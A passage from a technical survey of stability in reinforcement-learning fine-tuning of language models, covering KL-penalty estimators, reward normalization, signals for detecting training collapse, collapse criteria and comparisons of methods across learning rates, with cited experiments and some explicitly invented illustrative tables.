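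The KL penalty can't replace clipping either. At the start of a run the policy equals the reference, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and don't restrain the first update. Because PPO-based RLHF fixes the penalties for each batch in advance, they don't reflect a bad second update until the next batch, when the policy may already be producing only bad responses. Even then the penalty is small. At β = 0.05, doubling a token's probability lowers the reward by only 0.035. The fully on-policy GRPO runs on Countdown collapsed despite a KL coefficient of 0.001.

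### The case for the KL penalty in *Secrets of RLHF*

Zheng, Dou and colleagues argued early on, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), that the penalty on drift from the reference model is the most important safeguard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model against a learned reward, with a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, sampling batches of 128 and training batches of 32.

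Plain PPO led to the pattern collapse described earlier, a form of overoptimization. The training loss converged smoothly and the learned reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the later responses better. The responses got longer, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew, and its perplexity on its own text fell, meaning it assigned that text higher probability.

The researchers then compared ways of restraining the policy:

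| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Same failure as plain PPO |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | Stable for a time, but length and KL kept rising |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar to reward clipping, but harder to tune |
| Changing the range of ratio clipping | Little effect, and less stable than with a KL penalty |
| Entropy bonus | Stable if tuned well, but a 10% change in one threshold made runs fail |
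| Token-level KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable for much longer |

Only the entropy bonus and the KL penalty gave lasting stability. Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was sensitive and had no clear advantage to make up for it. An earlier team at Anthropic found no significant effect from a KL penalty, but its coefficient was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the one Zheng and colleagues used. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the model collapsed at coefficients below 0.05, which also suggests that the size of the coefficient matters.

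The comparison relies mostly on training curves, one of which shows the KL divergence that the penalty is designed to lower. With the penalty, the divergence stayed close to zero, so part of the stability may come from the policy hardly changing. The researchers report that response quality still improved significantly. When they raised the penalty coefficient, the policy stayed closer to the reference but earned less reward.

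The final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with normalized and clipped rewards, a pretrained critic, gradient-norm clipping, value-loss clipping, a small buffer of rollouts and some continued training on ordinary text. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness, human annotators preferred the English PPO-max model to its starting point in 62% of comparisons and preferred the starting point in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results are good evidence that the combination works, but the long run doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

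### From 350 to 950 steps in Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, starting with an RLHF stage. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, GRPO runs collapsed early in training. To prevent this, the researchers used a KL penalty, averaged the loss differently, and squashed the rewards.

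How the loss is averaged determines how much long responses count. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. A *token-level* loss averages over all 1,000 tokens, so the long response gets 90% of the weight. A *sequence-level* loss averages within each response first, so each response gets half. Wang and colleagues found that switching to the sequence-level loss limited large increases in response length.

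To squash the rewards, they subtract the group's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and apply tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. If four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 10, normalization turns the 10 into 1.70, and tanh reduces that to 0.94. The order of these steps matters because running GRPO's usual normalization again after tanh would return the value to 1.69 and undo nearly all of the squashing.

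| Setting, all with a KL coefficient of 0.001 | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| Sequence-level loss and squashed rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

ArenaHard uses a judge model to compare answers to difficult user requests, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The step numbers mark the best checkpoint before each collapse.

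Every row includes the same KL penalty, so the gain from 350 to 950 steps comes from the averaging and the squashing. The run in the first row collapsed early despite a KL coefficient of 0.001. Wang and colleagues recommend adding a KL term when a run collapses early, but this comparison doesn't test that advice. Over the last 400 steps, the raw ArenaHard score rose by two points while the style-adjusted score and the mathematics score fell, which suggests that some of the extra training improved style.

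With a better reward model, all three remedies were unnecessary. Using a 72-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy, the run with all three reached 90.0 on ArenaHard at step 500, and a run with no KL penalty and a token-level loss reached 91.0 at step 600. The policy was different from the one in the table, so these runs alone don't show that the reward model made the difference. A separate comparison kept the 7-billion-parameter policy and changed only the size of the reward model. With the small reward model, the policy increased its reward by writing longer answers, while the largest one kept response lengths much more stable and produced the best style-adjusted scores.

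The final recipe uses one update per batch and no KL penalty. It also draws its prompts from the data used to train the reward model, because unfamiliar prompts often led to instability or collapse. For these models, improving the reward worked at least as well as restraining the policy.

### Keeping the range of possible answers

A policy can also lose variety without losing quality. *Escaping Policy Contraction* (ICLR 2026) measures this loss with the *support retention ratio*. RLHF usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, and the ratio is the share of that model's responses that still have a non-negligible probability after reinforcement learning.

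The paper's method, Contraction-Aware PPO (CaPPO), treats the reward, the entropy and the KL divergence from the reference as three objectives. It combines their gradients into the shortest possible weighted average, which improves all three objectives whenever any direction can. For example, if two objectives have gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the sum (1, 1) improves the first but leaves the second unchanged to first order. The shortest average, (0.2, 0.6), improves both at the same rate. A controller also steers the policy's entropy towards a target.

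CaPPO's win rate was 2 to 4 points higher than PPO's across three datasets of human or AI preferences and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its retention ratio was 0.2 to 0.3 higher, so 20 to 30 more of every 100 original responses remained available. The gains held under different sampling settings and reward scales. These results are direct evidence from preference data that a policy can keep more variety without losing quality. They are weaker evidence about sudden collapse, because they don't establish that a run would avoid collapse after an oversized update.

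### Errors that a KL penalty leaves in place

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes KL-regularized training as tilting the reference policy towards responses with high rewards. The tilt is the same whether or not the rewards are accurate. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.01, and the reward model scores it one point above the only alternative. Under the formula above, the response's probability under the optimal policy is 0.996 at β = 0.1, 0.22 at β = 0.3 and 0.027 at β = 1. The penalty at β = 1 therefore prevents most of the damage if the score is a mistake, but also most of the improvement if the response really is better.

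The penalty gives little protection against bad responses that the reference already produces. Moving all the probability to a response with reference probability p gives a KL of −log p. For p = 0.5, the KL is 0.69, which lowers the reward by 0.035 at β = 0.05. If the reward model overrates this response by 0.1 points, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward produces it 88% of the time.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the point formally. They compare the objective under the learned reward with the objective under the true reward. Both contain the same KL term, which cancels, leaving only the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses. That error is at most

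√(1 + χ²) × E

where E is the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's responses and those data. If E is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 for a policy that has not moved. The penalty can keep χ² from growing, but it can't reduce E. It may not control χ² well either. In the earlier example of a token that rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence was 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence about 100, which raises the limit from 0.1 to about 1.

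A KL penalty also only weakly guarantees varied responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response that has some under the reference, but that probability can be negligible. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, their rewards differ by one point and β = 0.1, the lower-scoring response keeps a probability of about 0.00005. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove.

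### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

Two training programs with the same β can apply very different penalties. PPO usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. GRPO usually adds it to the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. The programs also use different estimates of the divergence. With r = π_ref / π for the sampled token, the two most common are

k1 = −log r and k3 = r − 1 − log r

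Take the policy from the first section that moved from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2):

| Token | Reference probability | Current probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.58 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| maybe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both estimates average 0.23 under the current policy, which is the correct KL divergence. But subtracting k1 from the reward raises the reward for "yes" and lowers it for "no", which pulls the policy back towards the reference. Subtracting k3 lowers the reward most for "yes", which is already too rare, and so pushes the policy further from the reference.

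Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fully on-policy, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate and place | Average effect on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|
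| k1 in the reward | The correct KL gradient | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None, only added noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased, and can push away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | The gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token | Stable, but with lower final scores |

A safeguard against collapse can therefore cause collapse if the program applies it in the wrong place. Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better on every test. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, its scores were higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Larger coefficients lowered the scores of both versions.

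Shah and colleagues also trained on rollouts from older policies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown was unstable without a KL penalty, but both versions of the penalty that had been stable on-policy kept it stable at β = 0.005. This is better evidence than the Nemotron-Cascade table that the KL penalty stabilizes training, because here the researchers compared runs with and without it. However, the reward came from a checker, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty handles errors in a learned reward.

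The two stable versions also behave differently at extreme probabilities. If a token rises from a reference probability of one in a million to 0.01, k1 is 9.2, and it would be 23 if the reference probability were 10⁻¹². At β = 0.05, the second value subtracts more than one point of reward for a single token. With k3 in the loss, the multiplier on ∇ log π is β(1 − r), which never exceeds β for a token that has risen. It can become very large for a token that has fallen. If the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.001, r is 500, so the rare rollout that contains the token produces a multiplier 499 times the size of β. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, reports gradient spikes with k3 and steady gradients with k2, which is half the squared log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized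 GRPO* (2026) proves that k2 in the loss has the correct average gradient when the data are on-policy.

The problem is worse for robots with continuous actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that kept a reference policy's average action fixed and shrank its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and its gradients exploded, and the returns collapsed or stayed low. The problem should be milder in language models because the penalty grows only logarithmically as the reference policy's token probabilities shrink.

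One remedy is to clip each response's log-ratio to the interval from −τ to τ. Tang and colleagues show that this reduces the sampling noise but introduces an error that more data can't remove. Clipping also stops the penalty from growing when a response already past τ drifts further.

### Rewards, gradients and the critic

Normalizing rewards or advantages protects an update from a few extreme scores. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments it postponed overoptimization, and squashing the rewards in Nemotron-Cascade was followed by 400 more usable steps. Neither result suggests that normalization can correct a consistently wrong reward model, since it keeps the order of the scores. Normalization can also help when a prompt's responses have nearly equal rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient vanishes in this case, even with a KL penalty. Dividing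 by the standard deviation restores the size of the gradient, but it also amplifies noise.

Gradient-norm clipping limits the effect of a single batch with an unusually large gradient. Adam already keeps such a spike from moving a parameter more than about three times the usual step, and clipping can remove most of that excess. Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference between runs with different clipping limits. Their runs may have had no large spikes, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit when spikes occur.

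A new critic gives poor advantage estimates, which can send the first policy updates in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues trained the critic alone until its loss was close to zero and found that the policy then trained more stably. Whether the critic started from the reward model or the fine-tuned language model made little difference in the end. Lin and colleagues' restart with a new critic is weaker evidence for the same point. Pretraining the critic can't keep it accurate once the policy starts to produce text unlike the critic's training data.

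### Stopping when the KL divergence gets too high

Early stopping on KL can mean skipping the remaining updates on a batch once the divergence from the old policy passes a limit. For example, suppose the trainer plans eight similar updates, the divergence after k updates is 0.0003k², and the limit is 0.01. The sixth update exceeds the limit, so the trainer skips the last two. This addresses overuse of the batch, but the trainer checks the divergence only after each step, so it can't undo a first step that was far too large unless it also restores the previous parameters.

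To limit overoptimization over a whole run, the trainer can stop at a chosen divergence from the reference or go back to a checkpoint from before that point. The evidence for this is indirect. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping in their experiments, and Zheng and colleagues argue from their reward distributions that the best policy appears before pattern collapse begins. The right limit is hard to know in advance because the same divergence can come from learning something useful or from exploiting the reward model.

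| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Overuse of one batch | A single oversized step, or slow drift over many batches | Strong when the trainer reuses batches heavily, mostly with checked answers |
| KL penalty from the reference | Total drift, and overoptimization far from the reference | Reward errors near the reference, or a sudden failure within a batch | Longer stable training with learned rewards, and stabler training on old rollouts with checked answers |
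| Joint reward, entropy and KL updates | Loss of variety | Errors in the reward model | Higher win rates and retention on three preference datasets |
| Sequence-level loss | Rapidly growing responses | Short responses that exploit the reward | Best checkpoint moved from step 350 to 550 |
| Reward normalization or squashing | Extreme scores | A consistently wrong reward | Best checkpoint moved from step 550 to 950; only a delay in older PPO runs |
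| Gradient-norm clipping | One unusually large gradient | Many ordinary gradients in a bad direction | No visible effect in the RLHF test |
| Critic pretraining | Bad advantages early in a run | A critic that fails later | Stabler PPO training curves |
| KL early stopping within a batch | Too many updates on the same rollouts | An oversized first step | Indirect |
| KL limit for the whole run | Late overoptimization | Reward errors near the reference | Indirect |
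| Larger reward model and familiar prompts | Misleading rewards | Oversized updates | Stable RLHF without a KL penalty in Nemotron-Cascade |

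## Detecting collapse during a run

A policy can still collapse despite these safeguards, and it may not recover. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents that ended up failing every task. In one run, the agent did not recover after 120 more steps. In another, Wang removed the cause of the failure 70 steps after the first zero score, and the agent still solved nothing. Making the same change at the start of training prevented the collapse. Monitoring is therefore most useful while the policy still works.

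### Reward and its spread

With automatically checked answers, a lasting fall in the average training reward usually means a real loss of ability, although harder prompts can also lower it. The spread of rewards within each prompt's group shows whether GRPO or RLOO still has anything to learn from. For G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G and a mean of r̄, it is

σ = √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / G )

The trainer should compute the standard deviation of rewards across each prompt's responses, then average over prompts. If two prompts earn 0 on every response and two others earn 1, the standard deviation over the whole batch is 0.5, but the standard deviation within each prompt is 0, so none of the prompts provides a gradient.

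All-pass and all-fail groups both have zero reward spread, so their shares should be plotted separately. In two of Wang's collapsing runs, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100%, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%. Learning can continue even when many groups have zero spread. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training with verifiable rewards on a few GPUs, describes a mathematics run in which the loss was zero on 70% of steps but the model learned steadily from the rest.

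With a learned reward, where exact ties are rare, the useful comparison is between the current spread and the spread early in the run.

### Why a learned reward can't certify health

The average learned reward is the average quality of the responses plus the amount by which the reward model overrates them on average. The trainer can measure only the sum. If it rises by 0.3, quality may have risen by 0.3, or fallen by 0.5 while the overrating grew by 0.8. Reinforcement learning pushes up both parts, so a sudden fall in the sum is more informative than a rise.

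Hand-written rewards can have the same problem. Verma trained a search agent with a reward that combined correctness with several measures of good search behaviour. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Monitoring RLHF therefore requires a second score, the average quality of responses to a fixed set of prompts that training never uses. People, an answer checker or a separate judge model can rate the responses. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is a weaker choice because it may share the first one's mistakes. A judge model can also be biased, for example by rating long answers too highly.

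For pass-or-fail scores, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n the number of questions. At p = 0.5, Verma gives margins of 16.3 points for 36 questions, 9.8 for 100 and 4.4 for 500. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a test of about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as large, or 6.2 points at 500 questions, but it is usually narrower when both scores come from the same questions.

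Detecting a collapse takes fewer test questions than choosing the best checkpoint. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 14 points, which is small enough to detect a drop from 65% to 45%. Running a small test every few updates and a large one less often would serve both purposes.

### Entropy, KL and effective sample size in one batch

Suppose the old policy generates eight responses, each a single token. An update then swaps the policy's probabilities of "yes" and "no".

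| Token | Times sampled | Reference probability | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio ρ | −log ρ | ρ − 1 − log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 4 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| no | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| maybe | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy, −Σ p log p, is 1.04 before and after the update. A policy can therefore change its preferred answer without changing its entropy.

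The KL divergence from the old policy, KL(π_old ‖ π), is 0.173. The last two columns are the k1 and k3 estimates of it, now with the old policy as the source of the samples. Their averages are

k1: (4 × 0.693 − 2 × 0.693) / 8 = 0.173

k3: (4 × 0.193 + 2 × 0.307) / 8 = 0.173

Both k1 and k3 are exact here because the batch happens to match the old policy's probabilities. With two samples of "yes" and four of "no", k1 would average −0.17, although a true divergence can't be negative, and k3 would average 0.20. Since k3 is never negative, its curve is easier to read, but a single token with a ratio of 100 adds 94 to the sum.

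The divergence from the reference policy, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has risen from 0.06 to 0.46. Estimating it requires responses from the current policy, so a trainer that computes it only when collecting rollouts, as is usual in PPO, logs 0.06 for this batch and doesn't show the increase until the next one.

The effective sample size uses the ratios as weights. The ratios sum to 8 and their squares sum to 11, so the effective sample size is 8² / 11, or about 5.8 out of 8.

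### How entropy misleads

In a real run, the trainer averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions in the rollouts. Verma calls this average the most predictive signal of collapse and describes a typical fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05. The suggested rule is to raise an alarm after ten consecutive steps below 0.10.

That alarm would miss a class of failures. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter models with rewards based on checked answers and four updates per batch. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. In Wang's runs, entropy fell before the collapse and then rebounded to between 0.39 and 0.52, so someone who looked only at the end of the entropy curve would have seen nothing wrong.

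Low entropy also occurs in healthy runs. One of Wang's agents reached an entropy of 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Verma stopped a promising run because of its low entropy, then resumed it, and it later had the highest held-out accuracy of the runs compared at the same step. A fixed minimum also doesn't carry over from one model or task to another. Verma's search agents had entropies below 1, while a group of mixture-of-experts runs had entropies between 2.6 and 3.8. It is safer to set upper and lower limits relative to the run's own early values on a fixed set of prompts.

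YSS and colleagues also estimate how each token's update will change entropy. For a sampled token with probability p, advantage A and ratio ρ, the predicted change at learning rate η is

ΔH ≈ −ηρA [ p log p − Σ pⱼ² log pⱼ + H ( p − Σ pⱼ² ) ]

where the sums run over the vocabulary and H is the current entropy. Take a policy with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With A = 1 and ρ = 1, reinforcing one of the rare tokens raises entropy by 0.132η, while reinforcing the common one lowers it by only 0.003η. Punishing a token has the opposite effect.

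The formula ignores the parameters that tokens share, but its running total had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with measured entropy before collapse. The total began to rise at about the same time as entropy, so it offers little extra warning. It is mainly useful for showing which updates to remove. When the researchers dropped the updates that would raise entropy most, all four runs remained stable to the end of the experiment. When they also dropped updates that would lower entropy, all four runs collapsed earlier than the unfiltered runs. For one model, collapse moved from about step 500 to step 250.

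This is good evidence that rising entropy contributed to these collapses. But the experiment used settings already known to collapse, so it doesn't show how often entropy rises harmlessly.

### KL divergence and clip fraction

The KL divergence from the old policy should reveal an oversized update, but many training logs don't show it. The trainer normally computes the ratios just before each update, so it never measures the effect of the last update on each batch. In fully on-policy training, each batch gets only one update, so the logged divergence is zero however far the policy moves. Running the model again on the same rollouts after the last update captures the missing change but takes extra computing time.

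The divergence from the reference policy measures total drift. Verma suggests a starting limit of about 0.5 and treats sudden spikes as a sign of instability or reward hacking. Any such limit has to specify whether it applies to the average per token or the sum over the response, because an average of 0.02 per token is a total of 20 for a 1,000-token response. The divergence starts at zero, so a large relative increase means little by itself. *LEGO-RL* (2026) documents a collapsed run in which the KL term rose to 150 times its initial level, but the falls in reward are more convincing evidence of collapse. The coding agent's training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, and its reward on held-out tasks from 0.230 to 0.014.

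The clip fraction is the fraction of tokens in the batch with A > 0 and ρ > 1 + ε, or with A < 0 and ρ < 1 − ε. In the worked batch with ε = 0.2, if "no" has a positive advantage and "yes" a negative one, the clip fraction is 6 / 8, or 75%. If the signs are reversed, it is zero, although the policy has moved just as far. Some programs count every ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and would give 75% in both cases.

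A clip fraction above zero on the first update shows a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Verma found that compressing the sampler's weights to 4 bits put 18.6% of the ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. In mixture-of-experts models, if the fraction of ratios clipped at the upper limit climbs towards 100%, routing changes may have made the token ratios meaningless.

### Effective sample size and the gradient

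If the importance weights are only weakly related to the individual gradients, the variance of the weighted average is about Var(g) / ESS, where g is one response's gradient. In the worked batch, an ESS of 5.8 instead of 8 makes the variance about 1.4 times as large. Huang and colleagues divide the ESS by the batch size, then multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of this value to its value in on-policy training. The on-policy value can be slightly below 1 because the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same response. If the ESS falls to a quarter of its on-policy value, their method halves the learning rate.

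The ESS of token weights can be high even when the ESS of whole-response weights is very low. With token ratios of 0.98 or 1.02, the token-level ESS is more than 99.9% of the sample size. In the earlier example, the weights of whole 10,000-token responses had a variance of 54, so their ESS is about 1/55, or 2%, of the sample size. The ESS estimated from a small batch can also be too high if the batch contains none of the rare responses with very large weights.

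In the asynchronous runs described earlier, the ESS fell before the KL divergence spiked. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) cites the same sequence as the reason for its method, which applies a stronger correction as the ESS falls. But the ESS gives no warning of an oversized step on fresh data, because all the weights are then 1 and the ESS is at its maximum.

The gradient norm, √(Σ gᵢ²) over all parameters, can reveal an unusual batch. In a long run with tool use and rollouts two updates old, Huang and colleagues recorded a brief spike followed by a rapid collapse. The trainer should log the norm before gradient clipping, since clipping cuts every spike to the same height. A high norm doesn't necessarily mean a large step, because Adam rescales the gradient. A norm near zero is ambiguous, as is zero spread in the rewards.

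### Text and critic errors

Some failures are easier to see in the responses. The trainer can log the mean length, the share of responses that hit the length limit, and the share that end almost immediately. The mean alone can stay constant while both extremes become more common. A simple measure of repetition is

1 − (distinct four-token sequences / all four-token sequences)

A response of 103 tokens contains 100 such sequences. If only 25 are distinct, the repetition rate is 75%.

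In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge mathematical proofs, with a reward that depended only on the final verdict. Before a collapse, the models began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or give abrupt verdicts. Some of these responses still reached the right verdict and earned the full reward, which reinforced the behavior. In the cases the researchers inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 updates. They added a judge model that checked for these behaviors and withheld the reward when it found them.

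Responses can get shorter or longer when a policy collapses. One of Verma's coding agents shrank its output to about four tokens, while Wang's agents usually kept acting until they reached the step limit. Longer responses may also be a normal part of learning to reason. Verma suggests tracking tokens per correct answer, which rises if responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

In PPO, a fall in the critic's explained variance can indicate bad advantage estimates, as can a rise in its loss like the one in the alignment-tax experiments. But the critic's loss can also be very low after the policy has failed. If every response earns the same low reward, the critic can predict that reward with almost no error, and the explained variance is undefined because the returns no longer vary.

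### How early the warnings come

Verma reports that most failed runs showed warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke. The five signals are entropy, the reward and its spread, KL from the reference, gradient norm, and the rate of incorrectly formatted outputs. The chapter doesn't list the runs behind this estimate or count false alarms, so the range is best treated as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

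Some of Verma's own runs failed faster. The entropy of the coding agent that shrank its output fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. If the fall was steady, entropy crossed the suggested floor of 0.10 around step 25, and an alarm that required ten steps below the floor would have sounded only after the collapse. In another set of runs, a search agent's number of turns became erratic about 15 steps before its reward fell.

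In a more rigorous test by Wang, agents played ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and earned a small bonus when their predictions of the next observation improved. When every attempt in a group failed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnified differences in this bonus. The agents learned to stay in predictable situations instead of completing the tasks.

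The warning rule raised an alarm once entropy had declined, prediction accuracy had reached 95%, and episodes had reached 95% of the maximum length, each at some point in the run. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to 14 others without changing it. The rule flagged all three collapses in that set, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It also raised an alarm in one of the 11 healthy runs. That agent never collapsed but later scored 38.6% on a larger test, compared with 42.9% for the baseline, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

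| Source | Warning | Reported lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Five training signals | 30 to 100 steps | Practitioner's estimate |
| Verma | Erratic number of turns | About 15 steps | Four related search-agent runs |
| Wang | Entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length together | 73, 53 and 13 steps | Three held-out collapses |
| Yang and colleagues | Repetitive or malformed text | Often 5 to 10 steps | Inspected collapses |
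| *LEGO-RL* | Agreement between sampler and trainer below 0.95 | None: 4 steps after learning stopped | One run |

Freezing the rule before the test makes Wang's result more credible, but the sample is tiny. The rule detected all three collapses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the detection rate. It raised one false alarm in 11 healthy runs, which gives an interval of 0.2% to 41% for the false-alarm rate. Even these intervals assume independent runs, but the three collapses came from the same game, model and type of reward. Wang also got the idea for the rule partly from two of the healthy runs. Several later collapses were never scored, and the rule doesn't cover a different failure in an 8-billion-parameter model, where episodes did not lengthen.

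The value of an alarm also depends on how common collapse is. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs collapse, and that a rule catches all of them but also flags one in 11 healthy runs. It raises about 18 alarms, of which about 8 are false. Stopping every flagged run would therefore end about 8 healthy ones. Saving a checkpoint and running the independent evaluation would waste much less compute.

None of these lead times comes from RLHF with a learned reward. Prediction accuracy, the most specific part of Wang's rule, has no direct equivalent there. Combining signs of a narrowing policy with signs of an exploited reward may carry over, but the thresholds and lead times must be tested again. The definition of a step also differs between experiments, since it may mean a single gradient update or a whole batch of rollouts.

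### Writing the criterion before the run

Lead time can only be measured once the moment of collapse is defined. Wang used the first evaluation with a success rate of 6.5% or less (at most two successes in 32 episodes) after which the agent never recovered. The decline began well before that point. YSS and colleagues count a collapse at step t if the reward falls below half its value at t within the next 50 gradient steps and then stays there for at least 10 steps.

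The second definition detects sudden failures but misses slow ones. A reward that shrinks by 1% per step keeps 61% of its value over any 50 steps, so it never meets the criterion, even though only 5% remains after 300 steps. The definition also doesn't identify a single step at which collapse occurs. If the reward holds at 0.6 until step 199 and drops to 0.1 at step 200, every step from 150 to 199 meets the definition.

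The next table shows an invented reward curve, with evaluations every 50 updates on prompts outside the training set. A useless policy would score zero.

| Update | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reward | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

One reasonable criterion for collapse is a reward below half the running peak for two consecutive evaluations. The peak is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.35. The dip at update 250 doesn't count because the reward recovers, so the collapse time is update 350. Another reasonable criterion is a sudden drop, to less than half the previous evaluation's reward, that lasts for two evaluations. Only the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 meets this criterion, so the collapse time is update 450.

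A warning at update 320 would come 30 updates before collapse under the running-peak rule and 130 updates before it under the sudden-drop rule. If the running-peak rule required only one low evaluation, the collapse time would be update 250, and the same warning would come 70 updates late. If the experiment ended at update 400, the run would count as collapsed under the running-peak rule but as having survived under the sudden-drop rule.

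A usable criterion for RLHF could adapt the earlier definition of collapse: "The run has collapsed if its lead in score over a useless policy stays below half its peak value for three consecutive evaluations. We evaluate every 20 updates, up to update 1,000, on 500 held-out prompts scored independently of the reward model." The collapse time is the first of those three evaluations. This version also counts slow declines because it sets no maximum time between the peak and the drop.

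The peak needs smoothing, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the true score. If the true pass rate stays at 50%, the best of 20 independent evaluations on 500 pass-or-fail prompts would be about 4 points too high on average. Using the median of three neighbouring evaluations reduces this bias. The criterion also needs a minimum peak, such as 10 points above a useless policy's score, so that a run that never learned anything counts as a failure to learn instead of a collapse.

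A run that hasn't collapsed by update 1,000 might still collapse at update 1,100. If its score first drops at update 990, the researcher needs two more evaluations to classify the run, so the plan should allow for them. Testing a warning rule requires letting some flagged runs continue unchanged. If the trainer lowers the learning rate after every alarm and no collapse follows, nobody can tell whether the lower rate prevented a collapse or the alarm was false.

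## Comparing the stability of methods under high learning rates

A collapse criterion determines whether one run has failed, but comparing two methods takes many runs. Researchers usually tune each method and compare the best runs, which is a poor measure of stability because tuning discards the settings at which a method fails. In the robot experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, for example, the best scores alone would not have shown that PPO without ratio clipping used much lower learning rates.

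### How peak score and stability can disagree

Suppose two methods fine-tune the same model at five learning rates, with ten random seeds at each rate. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Each score is the average over all ten runs at update 1,000, including any that collapsed. A useless policy scores 25.

| Learning rate | Method A: score | Method A: surviving runs | Method B: score | Method B: surviving runs |
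|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 58 | 10 | 57 | 10 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 10 | 63 | 10 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 70 | 9 | 66 | 10 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 1 | 67 | 10 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 | 0 | 58 | 8 |

Method A has the higher peak, but every measure of stability favours method B:

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak score | Best average score at any tested rate | 70 | 67 |
| Largest stable learning rate | Highest rate at which all ten runs reach the horizon (update 1,000) without collapsing | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
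| Width of the stable range | Highest rate divided by lowest, among rates where all ten runs survive and the score is at least 60 | 1 | 4 |
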